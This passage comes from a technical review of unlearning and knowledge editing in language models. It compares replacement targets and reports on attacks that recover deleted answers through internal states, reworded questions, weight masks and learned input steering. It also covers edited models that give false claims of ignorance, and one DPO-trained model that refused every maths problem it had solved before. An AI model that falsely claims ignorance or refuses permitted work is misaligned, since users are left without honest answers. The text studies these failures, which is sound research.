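T can be any matrix that the designer fixes beforehand, and *GROM* uses two kinds.

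Token suppression lowers the score of the word that came next in the forgotten text. For position j, the shift is −βα_ju_j. If the edit changes the output matrix, which turns the last hidden state into word scores, u_j simply picks out the score of that word. If it changes an MLP, u_j is the direction in the hidden state that raises the score most directly. β sets the strength, and α_j measures how distinctive the word is:

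α_j = max(0, 1 − frequency in the retained text / frequency in the forgotten text)

A token that makes up 0.4% of the forgotten text and 0.1% of the retained text gets a weight of 0.75. A token equally common in both gets zero, so the edit leaves words such as "the" alone. Setting every weight α_j to 1 lowered the paper's combined score for forgetting and utility in all four tests of this change, for example from 0.79 to 0.73 on TOFU when 5% of the authors were to be forgotten.

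Representation corruption shifts the hidden state in the same meaningless direction at every position, by a random unit vector multiplied by a constant. GROM uses it for multiple-choice tests, where suppressing words from the forgotten text has little effect because the model only has to pick a letter.

### GROM's results by type of shift

| Test | Shift | What should fall | What should stay |
|---|---|---|---|
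| TOFU, 5% of authors | Token suppression | Overlap with the old answer, 0.96 → 0.05 | Model Utility, 0.62 → 0.62 |
| TOFU, 10% of authors | Token suppression | Overlap with the old answer, 0.82 → 0.22 | Model Utility, 0.60 → 0.60 |
| MUSE News | Token suppression | Knowledge of the forgotten articles, 62.9 → 24.0 | Knowledge of other articles, 54.3 → 26.4 |
| MUSE Books | Token suppression | Knowledge of the forgotten books, 58.3 → 36.9 | Related knowledge, 67.0 → 65.6 |
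| zsRE, Llama-3.2 | Token suppression | Old answer, 32.8% → 3.5% | Unrelated fact, 28.1% → 28.0% |
| WMDP-Bio | Corruption | Accuracy on hazardous biology, 73% → 29% | Accuracy on general exam questions, 65% → 55% |

MUSE tests deletion of longer texts, namely BBC articles and the Harry Potter novels. WMDP tests dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions. The updates took 0.2 to 1.8 minutes on one GPU.

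Model Utility on TOFU stayed the same despite some damage to the model. In the 5% test, overlap with the correct answers fell from 0.98 to 0.83 on the remaining invented authors and from 0.93 to 0.72 on real ones. Model Utility is a harmonic mean, so small gains in components that started low, such as the Truth Ratio on real authors, cancelled out these losses. The damage is clear on MUSE News, where the model lost half of its knowledge of articles it should have kept. A model retrained without the forgotten articles scored 53.8 on the same measure.

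The strength, β, also matters. In the 10% test, raising β from 0 to 45 achieved most of the forgetting with no measurable loss of utility, but raising it to 200 reduced utility to 0.13.

On zsRE, GROM deletes far more of the old answers than ZeroUnlearn, which leaves 27.9% of them on the same model. But GROM changes only the output matrix there. Given the same prompt, every hidden state before that matrix is the same as before the edit, so the model still computes whatever it used to about the subject, and only the last step keeps the answer from appearing. The paper's evidence that its edits remove content from the weights comes from MUSE, where GROM does edit MLP layers. In that test, rounding the edited weights to 4 bits did not bring back the forgotten text, but it did for SimNPO, a training-based method.

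An explicit formula also lets a provider calculate how much one deletion request contributed to the update, without solving for the other requests again. Among the 400 questions in TOFU's 10% task, the largest contribution in the layer the paper examined was 4.2% of the size of the whole update.

### Reversed states and averages

*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* inserts a matrix U, called an adapter, after the MLP, so that the block returns UWk. This is mathematically the same as ZeroUnlearn's multiplication from the left, but the adapter stays separate, so removing it restores the original model.

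To set the target, the method first searches for the addition to the MLP's output that makes the *original* answer more likely, then aims at the negative of the resulting vector. This gives an ordinary least-squares problem. Pushing the output as far as possible from the original answer would have no solution, because the distance can grow without limit.

In the Space Needle example, the search might turn (2, 0) into (3, 0), which makes the target (−3, 0). Adding the other contributions of (1, 0.5) gives (−2, 0.5), and the probability of "Seattle" falls to 8%. The paper calls its objective untargeted because it specifies no replacement text. The target also reverses everything the MLP wrote at that token, including features unrelated to the deleted answer.

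ZeroUnlearn guarantees the removal of the old values and accepts damage where retained values overlap with them. The adapter method instead protects the retained values by only allowing changes along directions in which the retained outputs barely vary. It can therefore fail to delete a fact. As the paper points out, no permitted update can change the forgotten outputs if they have no component along those directions.

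*Compositional Concepts Erasing* (2026) sorts tokens from retained text into 500 groups, averages the hidden states in each group, and moves the state of every forgotten token towards a weighted average of the nearest group means. This target could be gentler than a random vector because it should lie closer to states that occur in ordinary text. The method trains the weights step by step, but the same target could be used in GROM's formula by setting T to the difference between the weighted average and the layer's old output.

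### What a user would see

ZeroUnlearn uses the end-of-text state as its target, which is meant to produce an empty reply. How often it does is unclear, because Lin and colleagues measured whether the old answer survived, not what the model wrote instead. The edit inserts the target in a middle layer, at the end of the subject's name, so the model still has to process the rest of the question before it answers. If the new value really is close to zero, the other layers will probably determine the reply.

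Token suppression, like the erasure objective, replaces the old answer with a word that used to be less likely. But the replies may not read like ordinary wrong answers. On the 5% TOFU task, a model never trained on the deleted authors still reproduces 39% of the expected wording, because a guess about an author's birthplace is worded much like the true answer. After *GROM*'s edit, the figure is 5%.

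Corruption would most likely make the model respond to open questions about the deleted subject with incoherent text. The WMDP test can't detect this because it only checks which of the given options the model assigns the highest probability.

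## Which replacement leaves the deleted answer easiest to recover?

In the main controlled comparison (Patil et al., 2023), which replacement hides the deleted answer best depends on how a tester looks for it. In GPT-J, a counterfactual target left the old answer fully recoverable from the model's internal states, but the answer leaked least with this target when the tester reworded the question. A maximum-entropy target removed almost all trace of the answer from the internal states but did no better than the target word "dummy" on reworded questions.

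This is an early result from three models released between 2019 and 2023: GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2-7B. Each edit deleted one fact with a one-token answer, and the tester had 20 guesses at that answer.

### One fact at a time in GPT-J

The internal-state test measures how often the old answer is still among the words rated most probable at the middle and later layers, and it requires access to the model's weights. The rephrasing test measures how often the model gives the old answer when the question is reworded. Anyone who can question the model can run it. Patil and colleagues also ran a second internal-state test, which looks at how a word's probability changes from one layer to the next.

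The table gives the percentage of deleted answers recovered after ROME edits on CounterFact.

| Target | Internal states | Internal states, second test | Reworded questions | Rewrite Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed edit, no change | 99.3 | 96.9 | 75.8 | 0.0 |
| Counterfactual | 99.2 | 99.8 | 20.1 | 99.3 |
| "I don't know" | 54.9 | 55.9 | 32.8 | 98.7 |
| "dummy" | 36.8 | 37.7 | 29.0 | 99.6 |
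| Erasure | 22.2 | 25.4 | 22.8 | 99.7 |
| Head Projection | 4.4 | 20.3 | 27.8 | 99.7 |
| Maximum entropy | 1.7 | 2.4 | 27.9 | 99.7 |

For the first row, Patil and colleagues tried to reach maximum entropy by fine-tuning the same matrix under a constraint, instead of using ROME. This had no measurable effect on the model, so the row's figures show roughly what an unedited GPT-J would leak. Compared with those figures, the counterfactual did nothing to hide the old answer from the internal-state tests, although the model almost always gave the new answer when asked.

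Every target reduced leakage from reworded questions, from 76% to between 20% and 33%. But the targets that worked best against recovery from internal states did not work best against rewording. After maximum-entropy edits, attacks recovered about 10 of the 587 answers from internal states and about 164 with reworded questions. The internal-state tests use the original wording of the question, so a target can remove the traces for that wording and still leave the answer recoverable with another.

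With 587 facts, each percentage has a margin of error of up to about four points, so the differences between 27.8%, 27.9% and 29.0% on reworded questions could be due to chance. The gap between the counterfactual and "I don't know" in the same column is too large to be chance, and so are most of the gaps in the internal-state columns.

Even when Patil and colleagues allowed one guess instead of 20 after a "dummy" edit, the second internal-state test found the answer 18% of the time.

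### Why rewording gets past the edit

ROME's formula suggests one reason. For any key k, the edited matrix returns

W'k = Wk + a(k)(v* − Wk*), where a(k) = (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

For k*, a(k) is 1, so the edit adds the whole residual. If a question has different words before the subject, its key is somewhat different and a(k) may be smaller.

In the Space Needle example, the other layers contribute (1, 0.5) and the old value is (2, 0). Suppose a reworded question has a key that also returned (2, 0) before the edit, but for which a(k) is 0.5. (This requires keys with more than two coordinates.) The target (−0.5, 0), which made "Seattle" and "Paris" equally likely, yields the value (0.75, 0), and the probability of "Seattle" rises from 50% to 78%. The "Paris" target, (0, 3), yields (1, 1.5), and "Seattle" rises from 8% to 50%. A flat target only just balances the old answer, so the old answer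 becomes the more likely one as soon as the edit applies at less than full strength. With a strong wrong answer as the target, the edit can lose some strength before that happens.

That fits the low figure for the counterfactual, but it fits "dummy" less well, since "dummy" is also a strong target. Perhaps a partial edit is enough for another city, which was already a plausible answer, but not for a word that started with a probability of one in a million. Nobody seems to have tested either idea.

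A rewording can also change only the words after the subject, as when "is in" becomes "is located in the country of". The key is then the same, so a(k) stays at 1. But the search optimized v* for the original wording, and later layers may combine it differently with the new words.

Patil and colleagues lowered the old answer's probability for the original question and five paraphrases together. This reduced leakage only when the test used exactly the same paraphrases as the edit. Leakage on new paraphrases was 29.3%, compared with 22.8% for plain erasure, and leakage from internal states rose from 22.2% to 56.4%. More aggressive edits reduced leakage but badly damaged the model's knowledge of other facts.

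### Where the ranking changes

The next table gives leakage on the first internal-state test in the other settings, again in per cent.

| Setting | Counterfactual | "dummy" | Erasure | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, ROME, zsRE | 20.7 | 36.8 | 41.4 | 2.9 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT, CounterFact | 98.6 | 67.1 | 39.2 | 34.2 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT, zsRE | 89.7 | 88.6 | 42.5 | 39.9 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME, CounterFact | 99.7 | 28.1 | 35.6 | 6.3 |
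| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT, CounterFact | 89.3 | 87.0 | 55.6 | 21.9 |
| Llama-2-7B, ROME, CounterFact | 64.9 | 62.1 | 15.9 | 3.1 |

With the same model and editor, the counterfactual ranks worst on facts from CounterFact but second best on facts from zsRE. On the second internal-state test, it still leaks far less on zsRE (45.1%) than on CounterFact (99.8%).

With ROME on zsRE, "dummy" also leaks less than erasure on the first test, but the difference could be chance. On the second test it leaks more, at 59.1% against 43.8% for erasure. The evidence for "dummy" is firmer in GPT-2 XL with ROME, where it leaks about seven points less than erasure on both tests. With MEMIT, "dummy" leaks more than erasure in both models, by 28 to 46 points on the first test.

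Maximum entropy has the lowest figure in every row, but with MEMIT that figure is no longer close to zero. On CounterFact it leaves 34.2% of the answers recoverable, compared with 19.4% for the Head Projection objective. It also does badly on the second test in GPT-2 XL, where it leaks 41.4% after ROME edits, compared with 34.3% for "dummy", and 61.3% after MEMIT edits, compared with 41.7% for erasure.

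The results for reworded questions vary as much. The counterfactual leaks least with ROME in GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, but erasure leaks less in Llama-2 and with MEMIT. With MEMIT on CounterFact, maximum entropy leaks most in GPT-J, at 50.8%. In Llama-2 the choice of target hardly matters, since the four in the table all leak between 51% and 56%. In GPT-2 XL with ROME they all leak between 3% and 6%.

The choice of editor matters about as much as the choice of target. Patil and colleagues suggest two reasons why MEMIT generally leaks more than ROME, though their experiments don't distinguish between them. Spreading the change over several layers (5 to 7 in their GPT-J tests) may itself make the answer easier to recover, or MEMIT may edit less forcefully, since it also does less damage to other facts.

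### Did every edit work equally well?

A weak edit leaks more whatever its target, so the ranking of targets could be false if the edits differ in strength. In GPT-J with MEMIT, the CounterFact Rewrite Score is 87.5% for "dummy" and 98.7% for erasure, which may explain part of the difference in leakage. The same problem affects the string targets in Llama-2, because their Rewrite Scores are low.

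Edit strength can't be the whole explanation, though. In GPT-2 XL with MEMIT, "dummy" has a Rewrite Score of 99.95%, but the first internal-state test still recovers 87.0% of the old answers. In GPT-J with ROME, the counterfactual has nearly the same score on both datasets (99.3% and 99.4%), but its leakage rate is 99.2% on one and 20.7% on the other.

The Rewrite Score is a poor guide partly because, for a string target, it doesn't measure the old answer's probability. Even if "dummy" has a probability of 99%, the old answer may still be the second most likely word, as "Madrid" was in the five-word example. Any list of the top 20 candidates would then include it.

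The comparison also favours maximum entropy because it covers the layers that the internal-state tests read, whereas the string targets and erasure cover only the final output. Maximum entropy therefore differs from "dummy" in both its flat distribution and the extra layers it covers, and the experiment can't separate their effects. A fairer comparison would also write "dummy" into the intermediate layers, or apply maximum entropy to the output alone.

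Another gap is the lack of a control model that never learned the facts. Some questions, such as which continent a country is on, have so few possible answers that 20 guesses will include the right one. A model that has lost a fact may still list answers of the right type, so some of the leakage must be guesswork. Guesswork probably accounts for more of the leakage with a counterfactual, which makes the model name a different sport or city and so keeps its answers the right type.

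The appendix tables may also contain copying errors. In the Llama-2 results, four of the six figures for the counterfactual also appear in a GPT-J experiment with constrained fine-tuning. For GPT-2 XL edited with ROME, maximum entropy and Head Projection have identical figures on both internal-state tests.

### "Dummy" against "I don't know"

The finding that a meaningless word protects better than a refusal rests on one model (GPT-J), one dataset (CounterFact) and one editor (ROME). The 18-point difference on internal states is much too large to be chance, but the difference on reworded questions, 29.0% against 32.8%, could be due to chance.

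Even the larger difference has several possible causes. "I don't know" is longer, so a single value vector has to make more tokens likely. The edits to "I don't know" were also slightly weaker, leaving on average about 1.3% of the available probability outside the target, compared with 0.4% for "dummy". Finally, "I" is a common word that can begin many sentences, so making it likely may disturb the rest of the model's prediction less than making "dummy" likely.

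None of these causes depends on the meaning of a refusal. Testing a three-word nonsense phrase and a one-word refusal such as "unknown" would help separate length from meaning, but Patil and colleagues tested only two other strings. Hossain and Kagal nevertheless cite the result as their reason for using "dummy" as the non-answer. They also extend it to two editing methods that Patil and colleagues did not test.

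### Why does a string target leave traces?

The most common explanation is that the model still retrieves the old answer and the new one outscores it late in the computation. The loss for a target string d allows this, because the derivative of −log p(d) with respect to the old answer's score is the old answer's probability. Once d has a probability of 95%, that derivative is at most 0.05, so almost no gradient is left to lower the old answer's score further.

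The loss also doesn't measure what happens in the intermediate layers. Suppose the only two words are "Madrid" and "dummy", and their scores halfway through the model are 4 and 2, which gives "Madrid" a probability of 88%. If later layers raise the scores to 6 and 12, the model outputs "dummy" with a probability of 99.8%, so the edit has succeeded by the usual measure even though "Madrid" was the more likely word halfway through.

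In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on GPT-2 XL, Llama-3.2 and Qwen2.5. They trained a single mask across thousands of ROME edits to look for a small set of positions in the edited matrix that keeps an edit in place. The mask sets the weights at those positions to zero rather than restoring their original values.

On facts not used to train it, the mask raised the share of cases in which the model preferred the old answer to the new one from between 0% and 7% to between 68% and 82% after ROME, and to between 70% and 78% after MEMIT, which had a separate mask trained on one edited layer. The masks removed between 4.5% and 15.3% of the weights in a layer. Since one mask has to work for many subjects, it can hardly contain each subject's answer, so most of that information must have survived elsewhere in the model.

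Holmov and colleagues attribute the suppression to attention. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer pushes towards the new answer about 35 times as strongly as it pushed towards the old one before the edit, and later attention blocks pick up the signal. In Llama-3.2, the increase at the edited layer is modest, and the attention contributions jump in layers 19 to 21. The mask removes these jumps. Keeping the mask in place during new ROME edits reduced the success rate from 98% to 38%.

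The mask is good causal evidence that an edit can suppress an answer without removing it. The evidence that later MLP blocks keep processing the old fact is weaker. Their contributions to the new answer follow much the same pattern as their earlier contributions to the old one, but this could also mean that they now support the new answer. Every edit in the study wrote a counterfactual, so it remains untested whether "dummy" or a refusal suppresses the old answer in the same way.

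Traces of the deleted answer may survive because the objective covers only the final output. Head Projection, which extends erasure to intermediate layers, provides a partial test of this. In GPT-J with ROME, it reduced leakage on the first internal-state test from 22.2% to 4.4%. On the second test, leakage fell only from 25.4% to 20.3%, and on zsRE it rose from 43.8% to 56.8%. Adding layers to the objective seems to remove the trace the objective targets, but other traces may remain.

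A third possibility is that old and new answers share features. A vector that pushes towards "Lisbon" probably also pushes towards other capitals, including "Madrid", while one that pushes towards "dummy" does not. This would explain why counterfactuals leak so much on CounterFact, where the false answer always has the same type as the true one. The figure on zsRE might then be low because its false answers resemble the true ones less. This is a guess, since Patil and colleagues did not vary the similarity.

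### Newer models and further training

Recent work confirms that edited models often keep the old answer, but offers little evidence about which replacement hides it best. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested five editing methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-3. Without changing the edited weights, they learned a single addition to the input that steers the model back towards its earlier answers. They report that it recovered 80% of edited facts not used to learn it, and that a version made of ordinary text recovered 49%.

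For these percentages, Baser and colleagues counted a fact as recovered if the model's top prediction matched that of the unedited model, even if that prediction was wrong. By their measure, the unedited models stated the correct answer for only 22% to 53% of the facts, so many matches must involve wrong or unfinished answers. The same additions raised the average recall of unedited models from 36% to 55%, so some of the effect may come from better recall in general rather than from undoing an edit.

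Their layer-by-layer measurements fit the idea of late outvoting. After a MEMIT edit, the old answer loses support mainly in the later layers, and the learned input restores some of it there. The edit's own contribution also shrinks, by 64% to 87%, because the added text changes the keys. But it shrinks about as much for facts that stay hidden, so this weakening is not enough to bring an answer back. Baser and colleagues say their analysis does not establish a cause, and they too used only counterfactuals.

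Hossain and Kagal varied the target when using ROME to edit Llama-2-7B on TOFU, but they measured Forget Quality instead of recovery. The "dummy" target scored 0.121, above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test showed no clear difference between the edited model and the reference model. With the incorrect and avoidant targets, the edited model produced no output for many questions, so they could not calculate a score. Even when Forget Quality is high, the old answers could remain in the model's internal states.

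The closest follow-up, *Unlearning Sensitive Information in Multimodal LLMs* (2025), compares six deletion objectives against seven recovery tests on models that answer questions about images. Tests that combined an image with text recovered the deleted answer in 45.5% of cases, compared with 32% for image-only tests. This result does not carry over directly to closed-form edits of text-only models.

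No later study of closed-form edits seems to vary the replacement target and measure how often the old answer comes back. The 2026 survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* still cites Patil and colleagues as its evidence that facts deleted with ROME and MEMIT remain accessible.

The effect of further training is a larger gap in the evidence, because developers often fine-tune a model after editing it. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues studied this problem in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025), but no study appears to have compared "dummy", refusals, erasure and maximum entropy after such training. A target that depends on outscoring the old answer might be especially fragile, since fine-tuning would only have to weaken the new signal. A flat target could be just as fragile if a small change is enough to make the old answer the most likely one again.

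## Does the edited model admit ignorance, talk nonsense or state a falsehood?

An edit can hide the old answer well and still leave a model that misleads people. A counterfactual target makes the model state a falsehood, erasure often leads it to state one that the editor didn't choose, and a flat distribution tends to produce nonsense. A refusal can be honest, but closed-form edits are often bad at writing refusals into the model, and a claim of ignorance is false if the model still holds the answer.

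### Falsehoods and false ignorance

When a counterfactual edit works, the model outputs a falsehood that the editor chose. The editor at least knows the wrong answer in advance and can check that it isn't, for example, a real person's address.

Erasure produces falsehoods that nobody chose, as when Barcelona took Madrid's place in the five-word example. A flat distribution can produce them too. If the model draws "Val" as its first token, it may complete the word as "Valencia". Most other draws would lead to nonsense.

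The outcome also depends on how the software picks words. If it always takes the most likely word, even an almost flat distribution gives the same reply every time, because one word is slightly more likely than the rest. In the earlier example with 50,000 words, that word was still "Madrid".

False ignorance is a refusal from a model that still partly encodes the answer. Many of the refusals that Patil and colleagues wrote into GPT-J were probably cases of false ignorance, since reworded questions still recovered about a third of the deleted answers. The person who asked for the deletion may not mind, but a developer would be wrong to take the refusal as proof that the fact is gone.

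Whether a refusal is true also depends on its wording. "I have no knowledge of that" is true only if the deletion worked, but "I can't share that" may be true even if the fact is still in the weights.

The table shows which errors each target risks. It follows from how the targets work, not from a single experiment.

| Target | Falsehood written on purpose | Falsehood that fills the gap | False claim of ignorance |
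|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Whenever the edit works | Unlikely | No |
| Erasure | No | Likely | No |
| Maximum entropy | No | Possible, but nonsense is more likely | No |
| "dummy" | No | Possible in the text after the word | No |
| Refusal | No | Possible if the model doesn't complete the refusal | Yes |
| Avoidant answer | No | Possible if the model garbles the related fact | Yes, especially if the disclaimer is too broad |
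| Neutral internal state | No | Possible if other layers supply an answer | Unlikely |

### Editing an answer into a refusal

*Editing as Unlearning* tests refusal targets on the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, using TOFU's 217 questions about real authors and world facts. The models learned these facts in pretraining, unlike those about TOFU's invented authors. The main experiment deletes 40 of the facts and checks the others for damage.

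The main measure is ROUGE-1 recall, the share of words in the correct answer that also appear in the model's reply. Before any deletion, it was 0.82 for Llama-2 and 0.86 for Mistral.

The table includes three methods that are not closed-form edits. WISE stores its edits in a separate, trained copy of some of the weights. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model towards refusals. Gradient difference trains the model away from the deleted answers and also trains it on retained ones. GPT-4 wrote the reworded questions.

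| Method | Llama-2: deleted | Llama-2: deleted, reworded | Llama-2: retained | Mistral: deleted | Mistral: retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MEMIT | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 | – | – |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| DPO | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.43 |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.52 |

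In Llama-2, AlphaEdit removed most of the answers it was meant to delete and kept most of those it was meant to keep. Among the methods that left the model usable, its deletions held up best when the questions were reworded. ROME and MEMIT removed nearly all the answers, including those they should have kept. Merging several questions into one edit largely fixed this, as a later section explains.

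MEMIT may have collapsed partly because of the set-up. To save computation, *Editing as Unlearning* estimated the statistics of ordinary keys for MEMIT and AlphaEdit from a sample size of only 1,000. That can't be the whole explanation, because ROME kept the default setting and also collapsed.

AlphaEdit did less well in other tests. In the newer Llama-3.1-8B, the overlap with the deleted answers was still 0.52 after 40 deletions, and the overlap on retained questions was 0.85. On PISTOL, a set of questions about invented contracts that the models had learned in fine-tuning, 20 deletions reduced the overlap on retained questions from 1.0 to 0.25 in Llama-2 and to 0.12 in Mistral.

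None of these figures measures how often a model refused. ROUGE gives zero to any answer that shares no words with the correct one, whether that answer is "I don't know", a wrong name or a string of random letters.

On Llama-2, the paper gives MEMIT a probability score of 0.82 for deleted questions and 0.78 for retained ones, although the edited model's replies contained almost no correct words. The appendix defines this score as the probability of the answer that the model generated, not of the correct answer. If the experiment measured that, the edited model was producing very predictable text whatever the question. It could have been repeating a refusal or nonsense.

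### Why stock refusals went wrong

The first targets, random stock refusals, could lead to odd replies. When asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, Llama-2 answered "204 years ago" after an AlphaEdit deletion. The novel came out in 1813, so the phrase may come from a text written in 2017. The edit removed the author's name, and the model seems to have given another fact about the book instead.

Gradient difference did worse on the same question. The model named Jane Austen anyway and gave a wrong date for her birth.

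*Editing as Unlearning* attributes the problem to the random pairing of questions and refusals, and argues that a refusal written for the question helps the model learn the relation between them. The key–value picture suggests a mechanism. With a stock sentence, the value vector has to produce wording unrelated to the question. A tailored refusal repeats words from the question, which the model can copy from its input, so the vector has to encode less. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

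The unedited model writes these tailored refusals itself. *Editing as Unlearning* prompts it to show that it does not know the answer, to mention the people or things in the question, and not to mislead. The prompt includes three examples, about the author of *Harry Potter*, the capital of Singapore and the top university in the UK.

The examples mix two kinds of refusal. Two of them deny that the model has the knowledge, a denial that may be false after the edit. The example about universities states only that the model cannot provide an answer. Someone worried about false claims of ignorance could write all the examples in that style.

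Twenty people, aged 21 to 32, rated the replies from 1 to 5 for trustworthiness and entailment. A trustworthy reply was safe, honest and free of made-up answers. Entailment meant that the reply showed an understanding of the question, for instance by naming the book. The ratings counted only when the rater judged that the model had forgotten the answer. The overlap figures below are for 20 deletions in Llama-2.

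| Method and target | Trustworthiness | Entailment | Overlap, original question | Overlap, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit, stock refusal | 1.88 | 1.89 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| AlphaEdit, tailored refusal | 2.01 | 2.12 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| WISE, stock refusal | 3.16 | 2.82 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| WISE, tailored refusal | 2.93 | 3.21 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| DPO | 2.56 | 2.38 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Gradient difference | 1.55 | 1.73 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

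For AlphaEdit, tailoring helped most clearly on reworded questions, where it halved the overlap with the deleted answers. Trustworthiness rose by 0.13 points, which could easily be noise with 20 raters. Tailoring also made answers to retained questions slightly worse, with the overlap falling from 0.74 to 0.70.

The paper concludes from its WISE results that some editing methods are particularly good at producing refusals that suit human readers. AlphaEdit, the only closed-form editor in the ratings, deleted more answers than DPO, but its replies scored lower, at about 2 out of 5 on both questions even with tailored refusals.

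Better refusals don't always come with better deletion. With WISE, tailored targets produced replies that fitted the questions better, but their overlap with the deleted answers rose from 0.26 to 0.46 when the tester used the original wording.

### A single token that leads to a refusal

A single value vector can't easily produce a refusal of several words. The vector might make "I" likely but not the words that should follow, and the model could output "I think it's Madrid". *UniErase* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by adding a new token to the vocabulary. It trains the token to lead to a refusal, then uses a closed-form edit to make the model produce the token.

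Training changes only the token's two vectors, one for reading it and one for writing it. Gradient descent adjusts them until the model responds to a question followed by the token with one of many phrases like "I don't know". The objective also includes the original answer to the question without the token, so at this stage the model should still answer normally. During training, Yu and colleagues perturb the MLP matrices slightly so that the token still works after the edit changes them.

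The edit then makes the token the most likely continuation of each question to be deleted. The method finds its keys and values as ROME does. With K_f for the keys, V_f for the new values and P for a projector that protects retained knowledge, it minimises

‖(W + ΔP)K_f − V_f‖² + ‖ΔP‖²

Setting the derivative to zero gives the matrix that the method adds to W:

ΔP = (V_f − WK_f)K_fᵀP(K_fK_fᵀP + I)⁻¹

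This is a closed-form edit in the same family as AlphaEdit. As with MEMIT, an edit to a single fact with key k produces only s/(1 + s) of the residual, but here s = kᵀPk, the squared length of what remains of the key after projection. The edit produces 90% of the residual if s is 9, but only half if s is 1 because the key overlaps heavily with protected keys.

If the token comes first, the trained vectors supply the whole refusal. If the edit is too weak to put it first, the model may give the old answer in full. A garbled refusal therefore seems less likely than with an edit that writes the refusal directly, although Yu and colleagues don't make that comparison.

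In its largest single deletion, UniErase removed 400 facts about TOFU's invented authors from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The paper compares UniErase with eight methods that train the weights, and the table shows four of the nine. The forgetting score averages several measures of how far the replies have moved from the old answers. The score for retained authors combines the same measures for facts the model should keep. The DPO column is for the version that also trains on retained answers.

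| Measure | Before | UniErase | DPO | Training on "I don't know" | Maximum-entropy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting score | 11.0 | 79.4 | 79.3 | 58.4 | 78.0 |
| Retained authors | 86.3 | 82.3 | 0.0 | 78.0 | 41.9 |
| General exam questions, % correct | 62.8 | 61.9 | 31.3 | 62.2 | 27.9 |
| Maths problems, % correct | 69.4 | 71.6 | 0.0 | 59.1 | 38.6 |
| Maths problems, % refused | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

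DPO's result is an extreme case of false ignorance. The model solved 69% of the maths problems before the deletion and refused every problem afterwards. UniErase produced no refusals on the maths problems or the other three general tests. Yu and colleagues call it "entirely immune" to this problem, but that overstates the result, because the general tests have little to do with the deleted facts. Refusals are more likely to spread to other questions about the same subject, which the next section covers.

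The refusal rates cover only the general tests. For the 400 deleted questions, the main results give the forgetting score, so they don't show how many replies were refusals. All eight rival methods fine-tune the model. It's unclear how much the new token adds, because the obvious comparison is missing: AlphaEdit with an ordinary refusal as its target.

It is also unclear whether the model really lacks the answer when it refuses. The token is deliberately trained so that the old answer stays available, and the edit then sends the question to the token. If someone with access to the weights blocked the token, the model might give the old answer. This would be an easy test of false ignorance, but the main experiments don't include it.

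The objectives can produce very different results on the same question. One sample question asks for the full name of an invented author born in Kuwait City, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti.

| Objective | Reply after deletion | Kind of reply |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Leila Al-Sabah | Falsehood |
| Negative preference optimisation | Akbar S. Ahmed or Akbar Al-Sabah | Falsehood |
| Maximum entropy | "f o o" | Nonsense |
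| DPO | The name "is not provided" | Refusal |
| UniErase | "That's beyond my current knowledge base" | Refusal |

Like erasure, gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation lower the old answer's probability without specifying a replacement. Here both led the model to make up names, one of which belongs to a real anthropologist. Only the last row involves a closed-form edit, and one question is weak evidence, but the replies are what one would expect from the objectives.

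### Measuring falsehoods after an edit

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, measured false answers more directly, though they corrected facts rather than deleting them. They turned Wikidata entries into questions, kept those that a model got wrong, and used ROME, MEMIT and five other methods to edit in the correct answers. Their benchmark, HalluEditBench, has about 2,000 such errors for each of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

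HalluEditBench tests edits on questions the model gets wrong, because older test sets make editing look too easy. On three of those older sets, Llama-2 answered between 37% and 61% of the questions correctly before any edit, and ROME and MEMIT raised this to between 95% and 97%. On HalluEditBench, where every model starts at zero, MEMIT's success rate was much lower. An editor that often fails to write a true answer may also fail to write a refusal, and the user would then see whatever the model produces instead.

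Huang and colleagues also asked other questions about the edited subject, such as who runs a company after an edit to the name of its chief scientist. ROME and MEMIT unintentionally changed more than 60% of these answers in Llama-3 and Mistral. A changed answer isn't necessarily a new falsehood, because it may have gone from wrong to right or from one wrong answer to another.

Their multi-step questions are relevant to false ignorance. If an edit changes OpenAI's chief scientist from Ilya Sutskever to Jakub Pachocki, the model's answer about where the chief scientist was born should change too. After most kinds of edit, including ROME and MEMIT, the models mostly did worse on such questions than before the edit. Huang and colleagues suspect that models may memorise answers to multi-step questions instead of working them out. If so, a model could deny knowing who holds a post and still state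 where that person was born.

HalluEditBench also tests edits by telling the model repeatedly that its answer is wrong. Edits made with ROME and MEMIT held up well in Llama-3 and Mistral, but edits made with all the methods soon failed in Llama-2. A user who doubts a refusal might push back in the same way, but HalluEditBench doesn't test refusals, so it can't show whether the old answer would return.

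### Should the model refuse or guess?

The standard for a good reply differs between these experiments. *Editing as Unlearning* bases its case for refusals on the claim that a chat model admits ignorance of data it never saw. A refusal also spares the user a false answer, which is a good reason to prefer refusals even if a model that never saw the data wouldn't refuse.

The claim about unseen data is doubtful, because chat models often guess. Huang and colleagues collected between 12,619 and 14,366 wrong answers from each of their three models before making any edits. Some of these may be refusals, since they selected questions by comparing replies with the correct answer. Even so, a model that lacks a fact can't be relied on to admit it.

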